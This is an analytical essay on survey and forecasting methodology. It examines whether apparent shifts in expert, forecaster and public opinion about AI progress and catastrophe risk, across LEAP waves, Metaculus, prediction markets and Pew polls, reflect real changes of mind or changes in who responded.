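A change in who responded can't explain these rises, and chance is unlikely to. At least 204 of the 264 participants must be experts, since there are only 60 superforecasters. With that many experts, a rise of 0.20 would fall within the usual margin of error only if individual changes had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average change) of at least about 1.5 levels. The superforecasters' changes would need a similar standard deviation. But 74% of participants moved by one level or less, so the actual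 standard deviations were probably smaller.

Noise makes it hard to say how many people changed their minds. Fifteen percent of participants rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If these are shares of the 264, about 40 people rose and 29 fell, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Perhaps noise alone moved 11% in each direction, and only the remaining 4% changed their minds. The average is more reliable because random moves up and down largely cancel out.

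The institute also reports which level each person considered most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, but this measure can exaggerate small revisions. If someone lowers their probability for Level 7 from 31% to 30% and raises Level 8 from 30% to 31%, their most likely level changes even though their probabilities have barely moved.

Asking the question a third time would help separate lasting revisions from noise. Until then, the panel members' written explanations, which total 1.7 million words for the first three waves, are a partial substitute. If someone's forecast has risen and their explanation now cites evidence that appeared after the first wave, they have probably changed their mind. If their explanation is much the same, the rise is more likely to be noise.

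### Who left LEAP

The 264 people who answered both waves are about two-thirds of the 399 experts and superforecasters who took part early on. The institute's summary of Wave 8 doesn't compare them with those who left, but the early waves show which kinds of members were most likely to be missing. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists how many of each kind responded.

| | Completed any of the first three waves | Completed Wave 2 | Missing from Wave 2 |
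|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 63 | 17% |
| Industry staff | 76 | 57 | 25% |
| Economists | 68 | 60 | 12% |
| Policy researchers | 119 | 97 | 18% |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 58 | 3% |

Murphy and colleagues report that expert completions fell 23% between the first two waves. That doesn't fit the other figures. With 277 completions in Wave 2, a 23% fall would mean about 360 experts had answered Wave 1, but only 339 completed any early wave. If all 339 answered Wave 1, the drop was 18%. Completions fell about another 4% by Wave 3.

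Industry staff were twice as likely as economists to miss Wave 2. This probably had little effect on the averages, since Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of the four kinds of expert. Because those differences are small, the table also can't show whether people with particular views about AI were more likely to leave. The institute could check this by publishing the average first-wave answer of members who didn't return.

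Attrition would have to be quite selective to overturn the result. If 204 experts stayed and raised their forecasts by 0.20 on average, the 135 who left would need to have lowered theirs by an average of 0.30 for the original group to show no change. That is possible but seems unlikely, because people who leave a panel live through the same nine months of AI news as those who stay.

The result may not apply to experts outside the panel. The institute's lists contained about 4,000 experts, of whom 280 completed at least one survey. Colleagues recommended by members probably account for most of the other 59. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Weighting them down to 12% made no meaningful difference to the forecasts. That is reassuring about the level of the forecasts, but people who agree to think about AI for 44 minutes a month may be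 quicker to revise their views than people who decline.

### Conditioning in LEAP

LEAP gives its members unusually many reasons to change their answers. They read background material for each question, write down their reasoning and earn prizes for accuracy. They can also compare their forecasts with everyone else's when the institute publishes results. It published the results from the first three waves in November 2025, about halfway between the two times it asked about AI's impact.

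A superforecaster who had expected Level 7 could then have seen that experts leaned towards Level 8 and moved closer to their view. The gap between the two groups' averages did shrink, from 0.36 to 0.17. Regression to the mean isn't a good explanation, because the institute chose superforecasters for their record, not their answers to this question. But rapid progress in AI could also have narrowed the gap by persuading the more cautious group.

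The public's answers barely rose, which is some evidence that repeating the question does not by itself push answers up. But the public spent less time on each survey, a median of 29 minutes against 90 for superforecasters, so they may have been less affected by what they read. Surveying newly recruited experts and superforecasters alongside the panel would be a better test.

Panel members probably raised their expectations of AI's impact, but that is different from becoming more worried. An AI could reach Level 10 by curing most diseases or by killing most people. The superforecasters, whose expectations rose most, were also the most optimistic group in Wave 8. About 70% of them expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public.

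### A baseline for catastrophe forecasts

In Wave 9 of LEAP, run between 19 May and 10 June 2026, members gave the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, first assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and then rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by its end. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

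| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute could later use these figures as a baseline to measure how individual respondents change their views. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the next wave, which ended on 7 July 2026 and dealt with the benefits of AI. No repeat of the catastrophe questions appears to have been published as of early December 2026.

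When the survey is repeated, it will matter that its catastrophe questions are conditional on how fast AI progresses. Suppose a panel member gives the median answers for 2100, a 10% risk if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress and a 75% chance of slow progress. (The institute also uses a moderate scenario, left out here for simplicity.) Their overall estimate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. If they later put the chance of rapid progress at 50%, their overall estimate rises to 6%, but their answers to both catastrophe questions stay the same. A repeat should therefore also ask how likely each scenario is, or ask for the overall risk directly.

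The forecasts for 2030 have a different problem, which is that the period they cover keeps shrinking. Suppose someone believes the risk is constant over that period and answers 1% in mid-2026, when four and a half years remain. In mid-2028, when two and a half years remain, they should answer about 0.6%, even if they are just as worried as before. This effect is very small for the 2100 forecasts.

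Wave 9 also included a question about a less extreme event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The question doesn't depend on a scenario, which makes it easier to repeat, but it covers disasters far smaller than those discussed in most debates about AI risk.

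### The 2022 tournament

The apparent change in expert opinion between the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and Wave 9 of LEAP depends on which Wave 9 figure is used. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and used nearly the same definition of a catastrophe. Karger and colleagues reported in 2023 that the median expert in the tournament gave AI a 12% chance of causing one by 2100. Compared with that estimate, the 10% from LEAP looks like a small fall and the 2% looks like a large one.

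Neither comparison shows that people changed their minds. The tournament's question didn't specify how fast AI would progress. Its forecasters spent months discussing the risks in teams before giving their final answers, while LEAP members fill in a survey. The tournament also recruited specialists in the risks it covered, whereas LEAP draws heavily on economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Most importantly, nobody has matched the two sets of answers, so the decomposition formula doesn't help. Some superforecasters may have taken part in both projects, so the institute might be able to compare their answers privately, though the questions would still differ.

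The tournament was a short panel, so Karger and colleagues were following the same people when they found that neither side materially moved the other, although the organisers had offered rewards for persuasive arguments. Individual forecasters could still have moved in opposite directions within each camp. But if months of organised argument left the gap between the camps almost intact, a large shift between two waves of an ordinary survey is a reason to check carefully who answered. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, though, and new AI systems may change the minds of people whom arguments didn't persuade.

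The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 2022 forecasts of the tournament's 169 participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Only new forecasts from the same people could show whether those who were wrong have changed their views on catastrophe.

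Zhang and colleagues could have measured changes in stated risk earlier, because their 2019 survey asked both the re-contacted researchers and the new sample the AI Impacts question about extremely bad outcomes. The published median of 2% pools the two groups, so it doesn't show whether the re-contacted researchers had changed their estimates. The data may still exist, but with about 49 people whose answers typically moved by 20 points, the average change would have a margin of error of nearly six points, so only a large shift would be detectable.

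### Repeated public forecasts by named people

Some forecasters and AI researchers publish new estimates every year or so, which lets anyone follow their views without running a survey. In April 2026, one forecaster charted how such people had changed their predicted dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

In 2023 and 2024, most people in the chart moved their dates earlier. Most who revised their dates in 2025 moved them later, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and the person who made the chart.

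This is good evidence about those individuals, especially when they also explain their reasons. It also shows a weakness of the three-wave test. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved one way and then back, so a panel that surveyed them at those times would classify much of their movement as noise.

The chart is much weaker evidence about experts in general. It includes only people who published at least two forecasts with specific dates and some indication of uncertainty. People who change their minds have a reason to publish again, while those who don't may see nothing to announce. Suppose 40 people follow the subject closely. Over four months, eight move their dates earlier and say so publicly, four move theirs later but don't say so, and 28 keep the same dates. All the published revisions would be toward earlier dates, although only a fifth of the group moved in that direction.

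The revisions are also less independent than separate survey answers. Well-known forecasters read one another's work and respond to the same new AI models, so ten revisions in the same direction may reflect only a few separate judgements.

The chart also has measurement problems. Its author had to decide which definitions of AGI were similar enough to include, and some people used different definitions at different times. A forecaster who first gives a date for AI that can do 99% of remote work, and later gives one for a superhuman programmer, may seem to have shifted their forecast by several years when they haven't changed their mind. The chart's author also rounded the forecasts to four dates and estimated some of the uncertainty ranges.

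A more reliable version would start with a fixed list of people, ask all of them the same question on the same dates, and record unchanged answers as carefully as revised ones. It should also ask about the risk of catastrophe, because someone can come to expect AGI sooner while becoming more confident that AI will be safe.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

A survey team without earlier answers can ask respondents whether they have become more worried about AI. Each person compares their own past and present views, so the team needs only one wave, and differences between samples can't distort the result.

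Asking people to recall their earlier views relies on memory, which can be wrong. Suppose a researcher put the risk at 5% in 2023 and puts it at 15% now. If they remember their old estimate as 12%, they will report a rise of three points instead of ten. People often assume they have always thought roughly what they think today, which hides real change. Recall can also exaggerate change, since someone who has read that experts are growing more alarmed may remember their own earlier view as calmer than it was. In communities that admire people for revising their beliefs, respondents may also like to think they have done so.

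Vague wording also makes it harder to tell whether someone has changed their mind. A person can say every year that they are "more worried than last year" while giving the same probability each time, perhaps because they think about the subject more often.

Selective response also remains a problem. People who have recently changed their minds, in either direction, may well be the most eager to talk about it. If 20% of a field has changed its mind and those people are twice as likely to answer, they will make up about 33% of respondents.

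A panel can measure the memory error directly. LEAP could ask its members what they answered in summer 2025, without showing them those answers, and compare what they remember with the record. If members who raised their forecasts tend to remember starting higher than they did, surveys that rely on memory are probably understating how much people have changed.

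## Forecasting platforms whose users come and go

Metaculus stores each user's successive forecasts, so it has something close to panel data for every question. But the community prediction, the figure most people quote, also moves when users join, withdraw or re-enter the same forecast.

### How the community prediction is built

Metaculus keeps only the latest standing forecast from each user. It numbers these from 1, the oldest, to *N*, the newest, and gives each a weight. The community prediction is the weighted median, the value with half of the total weight on either side. Forecast number *n* has a weight proportional to

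*e*^√*n*, where *e* is about 2.718.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) gives the same formula but describes *n* as the number of successive forecasts by one person. Metaculus's rule includes only one forecast per person in the calculation, so *n* is the number of people.

The weights rise steeply. On a question with 354 forecasters, the newest forecast counts about 55 million times as much as the oldest.

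| Newest forecasters, out of 354 | Share of forecasters | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 25% |
| 19 | 5% | 42% |
| 25 | 7% | 51% |
| 50 | 14% | 77% |
| 70 | 20% | 87% |

If the newest 25 forecasters all put a risk above 20%, the community prediction will be above 20%, even if the other 329 put it at 1%. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that about √*N* people must forecast or update to substantially change the figure on a question with *N* forecasters, which here means 19. On a question with 1,800 standing forecasts, the newest 57 hold half the weight.

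Metaculus illustrates joining and withdrawing with an example of three users on a five-day question. Alex forecasts 80% throughout, Bailey forecasts 60% and withdraws after the third day, and Cedar joins on the second day and forecasts 20%.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Bailey | 60% | 60% | 60% | – | – |
| Cedar | – | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
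| Community prediction | 70% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

The figure falls by 20 points in four days although nobody changes their mind. The example seems to leave out the recency weights, since 70% and 50% are simple midpoints between two forecasts. The newer of two forecasts always has more than half the weight, so if the weights were included and Bailey forecast after Alex, the figure would be 60% for three days and then drop to 20%.

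### Forecasts that nobody revisits

The community prediction can also stay the same while people change their minds. A user who forecast 5% three years ago and now believes 30% is still counted at 5% until they return to the site.

The weights are only a partial remedy, because they depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age. New forecasts quickly push old ones down the ranking on a busy question, but if nobody has made a forecast for two years, the most recent one still has the greatest weight.

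Metaculus now withdraws forecasts automatically unless their owners renew them. The default limit is 10% of the question's lifetime, which works well for a question open for a year. But one of the site's questions about AI catastrophe opened in January 2019 and closes at the end of 2099, so its default limit is about eight years. Automatic withdrawal can also move the community prediction when no one has changed their mind. If many sceptics forecast in the same week and never came back, their forecasts would expire together and the predicted risk would jump.

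Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* describes a button that lets users enter a new forecast at the old value. Reaffirming is useful evidence that a person still holds a view, but it also gives their forecast more weight by making it the newest. Suppose 100 people have answered a question, the oldest 30 forecasts are all 5% and the newest 70 are all 20%, so the community prediction is 20%. If 13 of the 30 reaffirm their 5%, they will hold 53% of the weight and the community prediction will drop to 5%. Real forecasts are more spread out, so the effect would usually be smaller.

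Forecasters who copy the community median make it slower to change. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argues that Metaculus's scoring rewarded people for entering the median on every question. One of its authors, a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by doing this without any thought. People who forecast this way seldom return to update, so their forecasts hold the median near its old value. Metaculus has since abandoned that points system, and it hides the community prediction when a question first opens, but anyone can still copy it later. A copied forecast is weak evidence of what the person believes, so even an exact count of newcomers would not show how many new opinions had been added.

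### The date of general AI in spring 2022

In spring 2022, the community's median date for the first general AI system fell by about six years, to 2036. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum called this a massive update, guessed that new AI papers had caused it, and urged faster work on AI safety. One commenter pointed out that the question required a system to do only four tasks, all nearly solved already, which was far short of automating all human work. Others noted that the median had been 2032 in 2020 before rising as high as 2047 in October 2021.

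Another commenter noted that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month, with about 60 joining within a few days. Earlier users may have moved their dates, or people who already expected general AI sooner may have joined. The commenter suspected that alarm on LessWrong and attention from a popular blog had brought in the newcomers, and couldn't tell whether their forecasts reflected careful thought or panic.

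Under the formula, the newcomers could have caused the fall by themselves. If none of the first 284 people had forecast again, the 70 newcomers would have held 87% of the weight, and the displayed date would have been close to their median whatever the earlier users believed. But if 70 of the earlier users had also revised their dates that month, with their revisions interspersed among the newcomers' forecasts, the revisers and the newcomers would each have held about 49%.

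A few days of forecasts could have moved the median date by years. When the question had 298 forecasters, a commenter elsewhere reported that the median had moved from 2043 to 2039 in a week, with nearly 18 new predictions. The 18 most recent forecasters would have held 43% of the weight.

No published analysis appears to have settled which explanation was right. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* includes a plot of the predicted date over time, which drifts later through 2021 and then drops sharply. People discussing the plot looked for AI results that might have caused the drop, and one described it as a steep update by the community, but nobody separated old users from new ones. A straight line fitted to the whole series fell by 5.5 years per calendar year and pointed to general AI in October 2025, while one fitted from 2022 onwards pointed to October 2023. Both dates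 have passed. Extrapolating such a line assumes that the same people keep revising their forecasts, but its slope may depend partly on who joined.

More sophisticated statistics have the same limitation if they ignore who made each forecast. *Kairosis* (2024) presents a method that compares the forecasts before and after each possible date to find when their distribution changed. It could probably locate the break in early 2022, but either a rush of newcomers or a change of mind among existing users could produce that break.

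The question's current figure is even weaker evidence about the people who answered in 2022. A copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved on 15 March 2026 shows a date of September 2032 and about 1,800 forecasters, so at least four-fifths of them joined after spring 2022. Those of the first 354 who haven't returned now have almost no weight. The date is four years earlier than it was in spring 2022, but possibly none of those 354 people has changed their forecast.

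### Recomputing the figure for a fixed set of users

Someone with user-level data can answer the 2022 commenter's question. They can recompute the aggregate on both dates using only the people who had a standing forecast on the first date, then compare the result with the public figure.

The recomputed figure should give each person equal weight. Otherwise the figure can change when members of the fixed set reaffirm old forecasts, as in the example of the 13 people above. Equal weights also let the analyst use the share of people above a threshold, and the decomposition for stayers, leavers and entrants applies exactly to that share.

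Analysts also need to separate users who came back from users whose old forecasts remained in place. Suppose 200 users had forecasts on a question about AI catastrophe in March. By May, 40 of them have revised their forecasts, 20 have reaffirmed theirs, 140 haven't returned, and 50 new users have joined.

| Median forecast | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 10% | 18% |
| All 200 original users, equal weights | 10% | 11% |
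| The 60 who forecast again, equal weights | 10% | 15% |

The public figure rose by eight points, but the recomputed one rose by only one. Some people did change their minds, since 40 revised their forecasts. The analyst still shouldn't report that the original 200 users as a group moved by one point, because nobody knows what the 140 who didn't return would say now, and the 60 who chose to return don't represent them. The analyst can report that at least 40 of the 200 revised their views and that the 140 were not observed again.

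A Metaculus employee used a closely related method to measure how much individual users contribute to the site's accuracy. The employee recomputed the community prediction without each user in turn and compared its score with the original. More than 90% of individual contributions changed the score by 2% or less, but on some questions with over 100 forecasters, a single person changed it by 5–10%. Even entering the exact community median sometimes changed the later score by over 10%, apparently because the extra forecast made the community prediction slower to move. To study a trend, an analyst would remove everyone who joined after a certain date and look at the change in the forecast instead of its accuracy.

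The calculation can include only a chosen group of users as easily as it can leave out one person. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* tests whether small groups of accomplished users forecast more accurately than the community prediction. An analyst could use the same approach to follow users who were already active before ChatGPT came out.

Few people may remain in such a group. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025) analysed 401 forecasts by 39 Metaculus users about an epidemic. The users averaged about ten forecasts each, but the median was three, so a small number of very active people supplied most of the revisions, and a count of forecasts would mostly describe them. According to the study, Metaculus also collects no demographic data, so an analyst who can't link forecasts to users can't reweight by age, profession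 or country instead.

### What outsiders can check

Metaculus (2023) opened a data service with aggregate forecasts on more than 7,000 questions. The current version requires an access token from a user's account. Its documentation describes one downloadable file as containing "individual and aggregated forecasts" but doesn't specify how much of the individual data an ordinary user can see. Only approved users can ask the site to recalculate an aggregate for selected forecasters. Researchers have also obtained private forecast data from Metaculus on request.

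Even without user-level data, Metaculus's public counts show how many forecasts on a question are repeats. The site reports how many people have forecast on the question and how many forecasts they have made in total. A person's first forecast adds one to both counts, while a revision or reaffirmation adds one only to the total. If a question gains 70 forecasters and 80 forecasts in a month, ten of those forecasts were revisions or reaffirmations.

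That can set an upper limit on how much existing users contributed. Suppose the question started with 284 forecasters and nobody withdrew. Existing users would have the most weight if ten of them had made the ten repeat forecasts after all the newcomers had forecast, but the newcomers would still hold about 66% of the weight. An analyst would have to save both counts at the start and end of the month, because a later total doesn't show when people made their forecasts.

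The download also includes a history of the community prediction, with the number of contributors at each point. If the full history has an entry for every forecast, an outsider could work through it step by step. When the number of contributors rises by one, someone has joined or returned after withdrawing. When it falls, someone has left, and no change suggests that someone revised or reaffirmed a forecast. Adding up the movements at each kind of step would show roughly when the figure moved because of newcomers. This might settle much of the argument about 2022, although the split would be imperfect because one forecast can bring the median to the edge of a large jump that the next one triggers.

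A simpler method is to compare the recency-weighted figure with the unweighted one, both of which the service provides. If the weighted figure moves much more, recent forecasters differ from the rest. Newcomers may hold different views, or returning users may have revised theirs, but the comparison doesn't show which.

Some users attach their current forecast to a public comment. Collecting these forecasts from users who commented more than once would give a small panel of named people. It would have the same weakness as other records of public forecasts.

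The mix of users across the whole site can change quickly as well. In early 2025, Metaculus reported over 17,000 competitors in a forecasting contest with the investment firm Bridgewater, more than ten times the previous year's number. Another contest had over 3,000, double the previous year's number. If 1% of the Bridgewater competitors had then answered a question about AI risk, they would have added over 170 new forecasts.

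### Questions about AI catastrophe

Arrival dates don't measure stated risk, but Metaculus also has questions about catastrophe itself. Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*, begun in 2018, includes a question on whether AI will be the cause if a global catastrophe happens by 2100. A catastrophe here means the human population falls by at least 10% within five years. Another question is whether a catastrophe caused by AI would reduce the population by at least 95%.

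Saved copies of the two pages show how the forecasts moved. The earlier copies are from about September and October 2024, judging by the news items on them. The last copies are undated but show more forecasters.

| | September 2024 | October 2024 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is the cause, if a catastrophe happens | 35% (368 people) | 37% | 30% (384 people) |
| Population falls by at least 95%, if AI is the cause | 65% | 68% (226 people) | 45% (241 people) |

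The drop in the second row, which looks like a dramatic loss of alarm, could have happened without any earlier user changing their forecast. The figure is 23 points below the one that Tamay's question showed in October 2024, and 15 people joined in that time. If nobody else forecast in the meantime, those 15 would hold 41% of the weight. If they all answered 45% or less, the community prediction would fall to 45% or below as long as about 16% of the earlier users' weight was also on answers in that range. It quite likely was, since the earlier forecasts had a mean of 60% and a median of 68%, which suggests a tail of low answers.

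The later figure from Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) comes with a range of 13% to 86%. Opinions that far apart may leave few forecasts near the middle, and a small change in weight can then move the median a long way. Earlier users may also have revised or withdrawn their forecasts. Readers can't tell from the published counts how many of the 241 forecasters still have a forecast standing.

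The forecast on the other question fell less, by seven points between October 2024 and a later copy of Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), which shows 30%. The number of forecasters rose by 16 between September 2024 and that copy, and the 16 most recent forecasters would hold 35% of the weight. Neither fall shows that any individual became less worried.

Different people answered each question, so multiplying the forecasts together gives a risk that nobody stated. At least 142 of the 368 people who answered the question about causes had not answered the one about severity. In October 2024, the forecast on a related question was a 30% chance that the population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. Multiplying 30% by 37% and 68% gives a 7.5% risk of near-extinction from AI. If the 30% stayed the same, the later figures give 4%, so the implied risk would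 have almost halved. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* warned that Metaculus questions on the same topic can be inconsistent because different people answer them.

Newer questions can be even more sensitive to a few arrivals. One is about how many biological humans there will be five years after general AI arrives, and a copy of it on Longterm Wiki shows an estimate of 8.79 billion from 41 forecasters. If all 41 forecasts still count, the newest eight get 54% of the weight. The estimate is also a poor measure of concern. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that everyone will be dead by then can still give a median above eight billion, and raising that chance to 40% might barely change the median.

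### Prediction markets

On a prediction market such as Kalshi or Polymarket, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share pays $1, a price of 13 cents is usually read as a 13% chance. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that Metaculus differs because its users state their probabilities directly. A market price also combines the views of a changing group of people, but it gives more weight to those who stake more money.

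A simple model shows how this works. Suppose each trader bets in the way that makes their money grow fastest in the long run. The number of shares a trader wants is then proportional to their wealth, *w*, times the gap between their belief, *b*, and the price, *p*. Every share one person buys is a share that someone else sells, so these amounts must add up to zero across all traders. That gives

*p* = Σ*wb* ÷ Σ*w*,

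the average belief weighted by wealth. If a sceptic with $900 believes a risk is 10% and a worried trader with $100 believes it is 40%, the price is 13 cents. A second worried trader arrives with $1,000 and also believes 40%. The price doubles to 26.5 cents, although nobody has changed their mind.

The price can move even when the same people stay in the market and keep their beliefs. If the sceptic loses $800 on a football match before the newcomer arrives, the price rises from 13 cents to 25. Real traders don't follow the model exactly, but a rich newcomer or a large loss can move real prices in the same way.

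The commenter who questioned the 2022 drop on Metaculus thought that newcomers and changed minds would be equally informative in a real-money market. That is reasonable if the aim is to estimate the chance of an event, because a newcomer who risks money may know something the others don't. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether existing traders were persuaded.

Markets also have a problem with extinction, because nobody can collect a payout if everyone is dead. A trader who fears extinction therefore has no financial reason to buy shares in it, and the price can stay low however worried people become. The creator of one online market tried to avoid this by promising a poll of experts in 2100, if humanity survives. The poll would ask what probability people should have given in 2023 to extinction or worse from AI by 2075. Traders on that market therefore have to predict the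 opinions of future experts, not whether extinction will happen.

The price of a bet that takes decades to pay out also depends on interest rates. If a market pays no interest, a share that is certain to pay $1 in 74 years is worth about 11 cents today to someone who could earn 3% a year elsewhere. At 4% it is worth about 5 cents. A rise in interest rates could therefore halve the price even if no trader's beliefs changed.

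An analyst with records of each account's trades could look for people who bet against a catastrophe and later bet on one. Such a reversal is better evidence of a changed mind than any price movement, but some traders may only be taking a profit or betting on where the price will go next. Markets and Metaculus also combine opinions by different rules, which complicates comparisons between them.

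## Repeated polls of the general public

Population turnover can barely move a national average between polls two or three years apart. The people who reach adulthood in three years make up roughly 5% of adults, and most of those they replace are over 65. The widest gap in concern about AI between the youngest and oldest adults in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) is 20 points, so replacing 5% of adults would move the national figure by about one point. Young adults have also been less concerned than older adults in every wave, so turnover should have lowered concern slightly.

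When answers to an unchanged question move by ten points in that time, the main explanations other than changed minds are differences in how people were recruited and in which of them chose to respond.

### How polls find their respondents

A pollster using fresh samples contacts a new random selection of people for each survey. A random-sample panel also starts with people chosen by chance, but those who agree to join answer surveys for years. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, from whom the pollster picks a group that resembles the population.

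Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* describes a panel of roughly 10,000 American adults. Pew mails invitations to addresses drawn at random, and nobody can volunteer. According to Pew's *Methodology* (2026), 12% of the people invited over the years answered a recruitment survey, and 74% of those asked to join agreed. By June 2026, 40% of those who had agreed were still active, and 86% of the members selected for that month's survey on AI answered it. Multiplying these four rates gives an overall response rate of 3%.

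Almost all of that loss happened before anyone saw a question about AI. People who join panels may differ from people who don't, which could distort measured concern in every wave. But the distortion can't change much in a few months, because most of the members stay the same. With a fresh sample, a new set of people decides whether to respond in each wave, so selective response can change much faster.

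Changing how a survey recruits respondents can create an apparent trend. In 2024, the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, gave its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey to its usual nationally representative sample and to a sample from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research studies. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports substantial differences between the two samples' answers, even though the Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex. If the institute had used one method in 2023 and the other in 2024, it could have mistaken those differences for changes of opinion.

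A change in weighting is often less serious, and readers can estimate its effect. The polling firm YouGov, which uses an opt-in panel, weights by party among other things. It weighted its April 2023 sample to 33% Democrats and 28% Republicans, while YouGov (2025) used 31% and 32%. In a 2026 YouGov poll, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. If the parties had held those views throughout, the new targets would have lowered the national figure by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

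Characteristics missing from the weights can matter more. In April 2023, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them. YouGov's list of weighting variables doesn't include AI use. If a recruitment drive raised frequent users' share of the sample by ten points and lowered the share of people who never use AI by the same amount, measured concern would rise by 2.6 points.

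Comparing results from two firms is riskier still. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of employed Americans concerned that AI might make their job obsolete rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026. YouGov asks workers a similar question, about losing their job or having their hours or pay cut. It found 35% concerned in June 2025 and 36% in the April 2026 poll that YouGov's *AI* (2026) reports. Comparing Quinnipiac's 2025 figure with YouGov's 2026 figure would show a rise of 15 points, while comparing YouGov's 2025 figure with Quinnipiac's 2026 figure would show a fall of five.

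### Pew's panel, published as separate snapshots

Pew has asked its panel six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned.

| | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Jul–Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | Jun 2025 | Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
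| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Nearly all of the rise came between December 2022 and the following summer. Alec Tyson, a researcher at Pew, told TechNewsWorld that 14 points in eight months was "a notable shift in public opinion". A change in measurement is an unlikely cause, since Pew used the same wording both times and ran both surveys entirely online. (The 2021 question was slightly different, with an opening sentence that explained what AI programs do, as the question list from Pew Research Center (2026) shows.)

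Selective response is also a poor explanation. Suppose the panel had the same members in both waves, nobody changed their mind, and 86% of those invited replied each time, as in 2026. For measured concern to rise from 38% in December to 52% in the summer, about 93% of the people who didn't reply in December would have to have been concerned, compared with about 7% of those who didn't reply in the summer.

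New panel members could hardly have caused the rise either. If a fifth of the summer respondents hadn't answered in December, the share who were concerned would need to have been 70 points higher among that fifth than among the people they replaced. Many panel members must therefore have become more concerned about AI in those eight months, even though Pew published only totals.

Being on the panel could have made people more worried, but Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) found that repeated interviews add little error to Pew's results. The question covers any concern about AI, from lost jobs to deepfakes, so the rise doesn't show that anyone came to see an AI catastrophe as more likely.

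The national figure has barely changed since 2023, but concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The sample shrank from 11,201 respondents in Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) to 3,488 in the June 2026 survey. Results for a single age group are less certain than the totals, but concern among young adults rose by eight points in each of the last two years, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

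People moving between age groups can explain only a little of this. About a quarter of the adults under 30 in 2026 were too young for the 2023 survey. If nobody who was in the group both times had changed their mind, the newcomers would have to be about 52 points more concerned than the people who had turned 30.

The figures by party show a similar pattern. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. The national figure fell by two points from 2023 to 2025, so if about half of adults lean Democratic, concern among everyone else must have dropped by about nine points. Some people may have changed party rather than their view of AI, so this is weaker evidence of changed minds than the figures for age.

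Pew also changed how it runs the panel during this flat period. In 2024, SSRS replaced Ipsos as the firm operating it, and Pew began to let new members answer by telephone. Only 126 of the 3,488 respondents in June 2026 did so. Even if they were 20 points less concerned than the rest, they would lower the national figure by less than a point. Pew must also have updated its weighting targets, since the 2026 survey is weighted to match the result of the 2024 presidential election. These changes could hide a small movement in the national figure, but it is hard to see why they would make young adults look more worried and people in their fifties less worried.

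### Linking Pew's waves

Outsiders may be able to measure individual change in Pew's panel. Pew Research Center's *Codebook and Instructions for Working with American Trends Panel Data* (2018) describes a permanent identifier for each respondent in the released data, QKEY, which analysts can use to link waves. Each wave is a separate download from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Datasets* page. Pew last updated this version of the codebook in December 2019, so an analyst would first need to check that the files for the AI surveys are available and still contain QKEY.

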